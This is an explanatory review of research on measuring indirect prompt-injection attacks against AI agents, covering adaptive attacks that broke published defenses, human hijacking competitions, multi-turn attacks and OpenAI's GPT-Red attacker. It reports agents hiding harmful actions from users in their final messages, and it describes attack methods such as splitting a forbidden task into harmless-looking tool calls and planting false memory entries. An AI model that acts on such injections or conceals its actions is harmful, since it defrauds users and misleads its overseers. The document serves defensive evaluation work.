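Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Three of the defenses add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate model to detect attacks, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The researchers used gradient-based token search, reinforcement learning, search with a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

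One evaluation on AgentDojo compared a language-model search for attacks with the benchmark's fixed attack template. The search could query the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario, and a scenario counted as broken if any query succeeded.

| Target | Fixed template | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defense | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 0% | 47% |
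| GPT-5 Mini with PromptGuard (a detector) | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard (a detector) | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON (a hidden second run) | 0% | 89% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B (trained to resist injections) | 5% | 96% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of seven added defenses, so its results can't be used to tell whether any defense helped. The search succeeded in at least 47 percent of scenarios in all eight cases.

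The search results measure how often an attacker with many tries can find a working injection, so they are not estimates of J(x). With 800 tries, even a success rate of 0.1 percent per try would produce at least one success 55 percent of the time. The search usually succeeded much sooner than that, with a median of 58 queries in the scenarios it broke on GPT-5 Mini without a defense. Even so, an injection that worked once may often fail when the attacker sends it again.

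Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. This is their judgment, not a measured ranking, because they ran the gradient attack on only one defense, which was designed against jailbreaks. The attack succeeded 96 percent of the time against that defense, and reinforcement learning succeeded 98 percent of the time. Hofer and colleagues provide better evidence that gradient methods are weaker for injections, because tree search beat the gradient-based attack GCG in their agent experiments.

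Human participants together broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search broke 69 percent. Much of this lead came from the number of participants, since hundreds of people competed against a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, one broke 75 percent and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

A success rate of zero can also be due entirely to how the attacker was trained. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacker model on easier targets first, its rate of success within ten attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra rose from 0 to 45.0 percent.

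Nasr and colleagues did not test defenses in which the agent fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading any untrusted text, because that design would have blocked most of their attacks. Such a defense would stop the invoice agent from making an unplanned change to bank details. It would help less if the user had asked the agent to keep supplier records up to date, because the change would then be part of the plan. Nasr and colleagues also note that these systems suit only a limited set of tasks.

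### What the optimizer was looking for

A search with a poor objective can miss effective injections, and checking the final state of the environment won't recover them. For example, an optimizer that scores injections by the agent's first response may discard one that would take effect at step 4, before anyone runs the agent to step 7. The final check then gives the correct success rate for the remaining injections but excludes the discarded one.

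Using the final outcome as the search objective can leave the search with no way to measure progress. Nasr and colleagues found that a yes-or-no score would have reduced their search to random guessing, so they gave it the target's output and a critic model's score from 1 to 10. Graded scores can also mislead. In the tree search of Hofer and colleagues, only about half of the attacks that the judge approved on Qwen3-4B passed the final check. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to make a model print a particular phrase, it learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score without showing anything useful about the defense. They therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

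The definition of success can also make the reported rate lower than the rate of harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final message showed no sign of it.

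Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5 percent of attempts. When it did take the harmful action, its final message met the other criteria for success only 23.7 percent of the time. This implies that it took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts, four times the success rate. Concealment matters if the user can still undo the damage. If a payment is final, the user loses the same amount whether the agent mentions the theft afterwards or hides it.

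### Short tests and long attacks

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for attacks that unfold over several turns. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments and covers five kinds of attack. One language model plans the attack, another writes the text and revises it in response to the agent's behavior, and a third judges whether the attack has worked. The researchers ran the attacks on six agents.

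Attacks succeeded most often when they split a forbidden task into tool calls that each look acceptable. These attacks worked in 73.3 percent of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 90 to 96 percent on the other five agents. Attempts to persuade Claude to do the whole task succeeded in 27.2 percent of cases. An agent that checks each action separately can evidently approve every part of a harmful plan. In these attacks, however, the user is the attacker and can steer the agent with new requests, which the sender of an altered invoice can't do.

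The closest equivalent for injections is an attack that adds plausible intermediate steps between the user's task and the attacker's. The attacker plants text in several tool outputs over at most five turns. Jiang and colleagues compared this attack with a single injection using AgentDojo's template.

| Agent | Single injection | Injections over several turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
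| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Testing only single injections would have made GPT-5.1 look almost as safe as Claude. The longer attack succeeded ten times as often as single injections on GPT-5.1, and neither succeeded on Claude.

The columns compare a longer attack that adapts to the agent with a single injection of fixed, well-known text, so they differ in more than the number of turns. In separate tests on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, Jiang and colleagues varied the number of turns. Success rose with every increase, and extra turns helped more than extra rounds of revising the text. But each extra turn also gave the attacker another attempt, made after seeing how the agent reacted.

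AgentLAB shows that agents are more vulnerable when an attacker can write to them repeatedly. It doesn't measure how often a single planted text causes harm many steps later. Such a text could succeed more or less often in long runs than in short ones.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a detector that screens tool outputs reduced the success rate of multi-turn injections from 79.9 to 12.7 percent on GPT-4o and from 21.5 to 2.8 percent on GPT-5.1. It did much less against attacks that plant false entries in an agent's memory, which still succeeded in 38.5 percent of cases on GPT-5.1, down from 51.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defenses designed for single injections don't reliably stop longer attacks, but their results are more mixed than this suggests. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker who optimized against the detector would succeed more often.

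The paper also gives an overall success rate of 69.9 percent for GPT-5.1, but the five rates it lists for that model average 60.2 percent.

### One attempt or many

The 0.5 percent attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is an average over about 12,000 attempts. Participants successfully attacked the model at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35 percent.

Neither of these figures can be calculated from the other. Participants made about 324 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had succeeded independently with probability 0.005, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios. They broke fewer than half that many, so the successes must have been concentrated in the easier scenarios or in those that attracted better attackers.

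Neither figure measures how dangerous a finished injection is. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks, and those found on Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. If this holds for Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker who has found a working injection has about 100 times the average chance of success. The average includes rough drafts and attempts by beginners, so the rerun rate is more relevant to a company that faces a prepared attacker.

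Finding a working injection for Claude Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts on average. The attacks that worked on it also worked on each of the other models in 44 to 81 percent of cases, but none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a more vulnerable model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore practice on a robust model and then send one altered invoice to a company that uses a weaker one, and the company would not see the earlier failed attempts.

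A test report should list separately how many attempts the attacker had for practice and how many for the final attack. Throughout the competition, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Success rates per attempt also depend on who takes part. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 28.8 percent of submissions attacking Gemini 2.5 Flash in one scenario succeeded without a defense, and 43.7 percent succeeded with Spotlighting. Spotlighting could have made the model easier to attack, but differences in the participants' skill, effort and experience are at least as likely to explain the increase.

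### Why a test can overstate the risk

Many tests leave out protections that a real product would have. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to turn off their filters so the competition would test only the models. They also ran most models without extended reasoning. When they reran successful attacks from the competition on Kimi K2, the attacks worked in 35 percent of cases without reasoning and 30 percent with it.

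Attackers can optimize against a filter, so a success rate measured without one can't be corrected just by multiplying it by the share of known attacks that the filter misses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search by Nasr and colleagues broke at least 90 percent of scenarios for three of the four detectors they tested. But their search had access to each detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't see. The filter's effect on a real attacker probably lies between these two estimates.

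Attackers in tests often know more than outside attackers do. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition saw the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed the agent to make. An outsider who alters an invoice may not know what the user will ask, which tools the agent has, or whether the agent will open the file.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants had this extra knowledge. That claim is too strong because, although the same participants would probably have done worse with less information, other attackers might do better, especially with automated search.

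Some tests also count actions that a person would have stopped. If the agent had to ask before changing a supplier's bank details at step 4, an employee could call the supplier and prevent the theft. But a request at step 7 to pay a familiar supplier the expected amount would look routine, and the employee would probably approve it. To judge whether a confirmation request would have stopped an attack, testers have to check what the request would show and whether the person would have a reason to refuse.

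In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. The argument concerns misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but it applies in part to delayed injections. Three barriers that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss 0.1 percent if they failed independently. If the same wording gets past all three, they could together miss close to 10 percent.

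Testing complete products would avoid some of these problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection, describes a three-week public bug bounty for injections against agents in software that companies ship. Such a test can include how the model interacts with the safeguards around it, if the organizers leave them on.

### GPT-Red's results on GPT-5.6

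Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's attacker model, GPT-Red, had a success rate below 4 percent against GPT-5.6 in a copy of the late-2025 competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers, according to OpenAI's July 2026 post about the method. GPT-Red could test its drafts on the target before submitting them, so the low rate on GPT-5.6 isn't simply the result of a weak attacker.

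OpenAI notes that the exercise left out system-level safeguards, so real attackers should succeed less often. It also says that its evaluations contain grading errors and ambiguous cases, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks over several turns. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the exercise mainly shows that the model resists a familiar attacker. The scenarios were new, but the model may have seen the attacker's style in training. GPT-5.6-Terra, a model in the same family, did much worse against a different attacker in experiments by Yin and colleagues, although the test environment was also different.

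The result also depends heavily on the test set. Wallace and colleagues measured robustness on strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain that they had kept out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of these attacks. The low end is partly due to selection, because one of the sets deliberately contained the half of GPT-Red's attacks that had worked best. By contrast, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attacker writes a message in the conversation instead of planting text in a tool output.

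None of the human attacks from the 2025 competition worked when OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.6. Replaying old attacks is a much weaker test than letting an attacker adapt, as the fixed template's failures against GPT-5 Mini showed.

The 4 percent figure is an average over attempts. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally difficult, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about a third of the time.

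The competition scenarios also provide little evidence about long delays. The attacker's text is in the last part of a prepared conversation, and the agent has to take the harmful action in its next turn. That turn may include several tool calls, but the scenarios don't test whether the agent would act on the text much later, after the user has given it other work.

### Severity and exposure

An attack success rate gives every success the same weight. One of GPT-Red's goals against OpenAI's vending machine agent was to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents. Another was to cancel a customer's order. Each counts as one success, although the first could cost the owner about $100 per item and the second might only annoy a customer.

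To estimate expected loss, a company also needs to know how often its agent will read a given injection and what each success would cost:

expected loss = runs in which the agent reads the injection × probability of harm per run × loss per success.

The invented numbers below compare an injection that makes the invoice agent order an unwanted subscription with one that changes a supplier's bank details.

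| | Unwanted subscription | Changed bank details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs per year in which the agent reads it | 1,000 | 200 |
| Probability of harm per run | 10% | 0.5% |
| Loss per success | $50 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $5,000 | $40,000 |

The change of bank details succeeds one-twentieth as often as the other injection, and the agent encounters it less often, but it causes eight times the expected loss. A benchmark that ranked injections by success rate would put the less costly one first. A test that ran the more costly one 200 times would record no successes 37 percent of the time.

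Late detection can increase the loss from an attack without changing the success rate. If the company notices the false account only after three monthly payments of $40,000, each successful attack costs it $120,000. A test that ends after the first payment would record one success whether the company went on to lose $40,000 or $120,000.

Exposure is hard to estimate from benchmarks because they usually place the injection where the agent will read it. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even low success rates matter when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day. But most of those inputs are harmless. If an agent reads 10,000 documents a day, one in 10,000 contains an injection, and that injection works 0.5 percent of the time, its operator should expect one successful attack every 200 days. If one document in 100 contains an injection, the operator should expect one every two days,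 even though the success rate measured in testing is the same.

Some benchmarks now choose scenarios partly by severity. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the competition that Dziemian and colleagues started had run six times by August 2026, with scenarios aimed at irreversible harm such as data destruction, theft of private data and unintended payments. A successful attack in such a scenario is more meaningful, but a company still has to estimate what each kind of harm would cost it.

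### What a test report should include

A reader who wants to judge the risk of delayed harm needs more than an attack success rate.

| What to report | What it tells the reader |
| --- | --- |
| The final state of the environment, including stored data | Whether harm occurred or could still follow in a later run |
| Rates at each stage, from reading the injection to the harm | Where attacks stop, and what would happen if that stage changed |
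| Steps from reading the injection to the first deviating action, and from there to the harm | Whether the test included long delays at all |
| Repeated runs of each finished injection | How reliable the attack is, and how much of its success was luck |
| Attempts allowed in practice and in the final attack | Whether a real attacker could do the same |
| The optimizer's budget, access and objective | How hard the testers searched, and what they may have missed |

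Rates at each stage are useful because readers can adapt them to their own systems. Suppose testers run one injection 1,000 times. The agent opens the altered invoice in 900 runs, changes the bank details in 90 of those, and sends the money in 72 of those 90, for an overall success rate of 7.2 percent.

A company whose agent always opens every invoice would multiply only the last two rates, 10 and 80 percent, and expect 8 percent. If a more capable model carried out every theft it started, the rate would rise to 10 percent. If an employee instead rejected nine out of ten false changes of bank details, the rate would fall from 8 to 0.8 percent. These estimates require the rate for each stage, not just the overall rate of 7.2 percent, and they assume that changing one stage doesn't affect the others, which the company would have to test.

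Finding no successful attacks means more when testers have done more runs. If an injection fails in all of 300 independent runs, its true success rate is probably below 1 percent, because a 1 percent rate would produce no successes only about 5 percent of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 runs, all failures, to support a limit of 0.1 percent. Both limits apply only to that injection in that environment. To show how much the search for injections varies, testers also have to repeat the optimization from the start.

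The optimizer's budget is most informative when testers plot attack success against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the testers stopped too early. A flat curve does not rule out successful attacks. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet on the 29 shared scenarios, people found working injections in every case where the search had failed.
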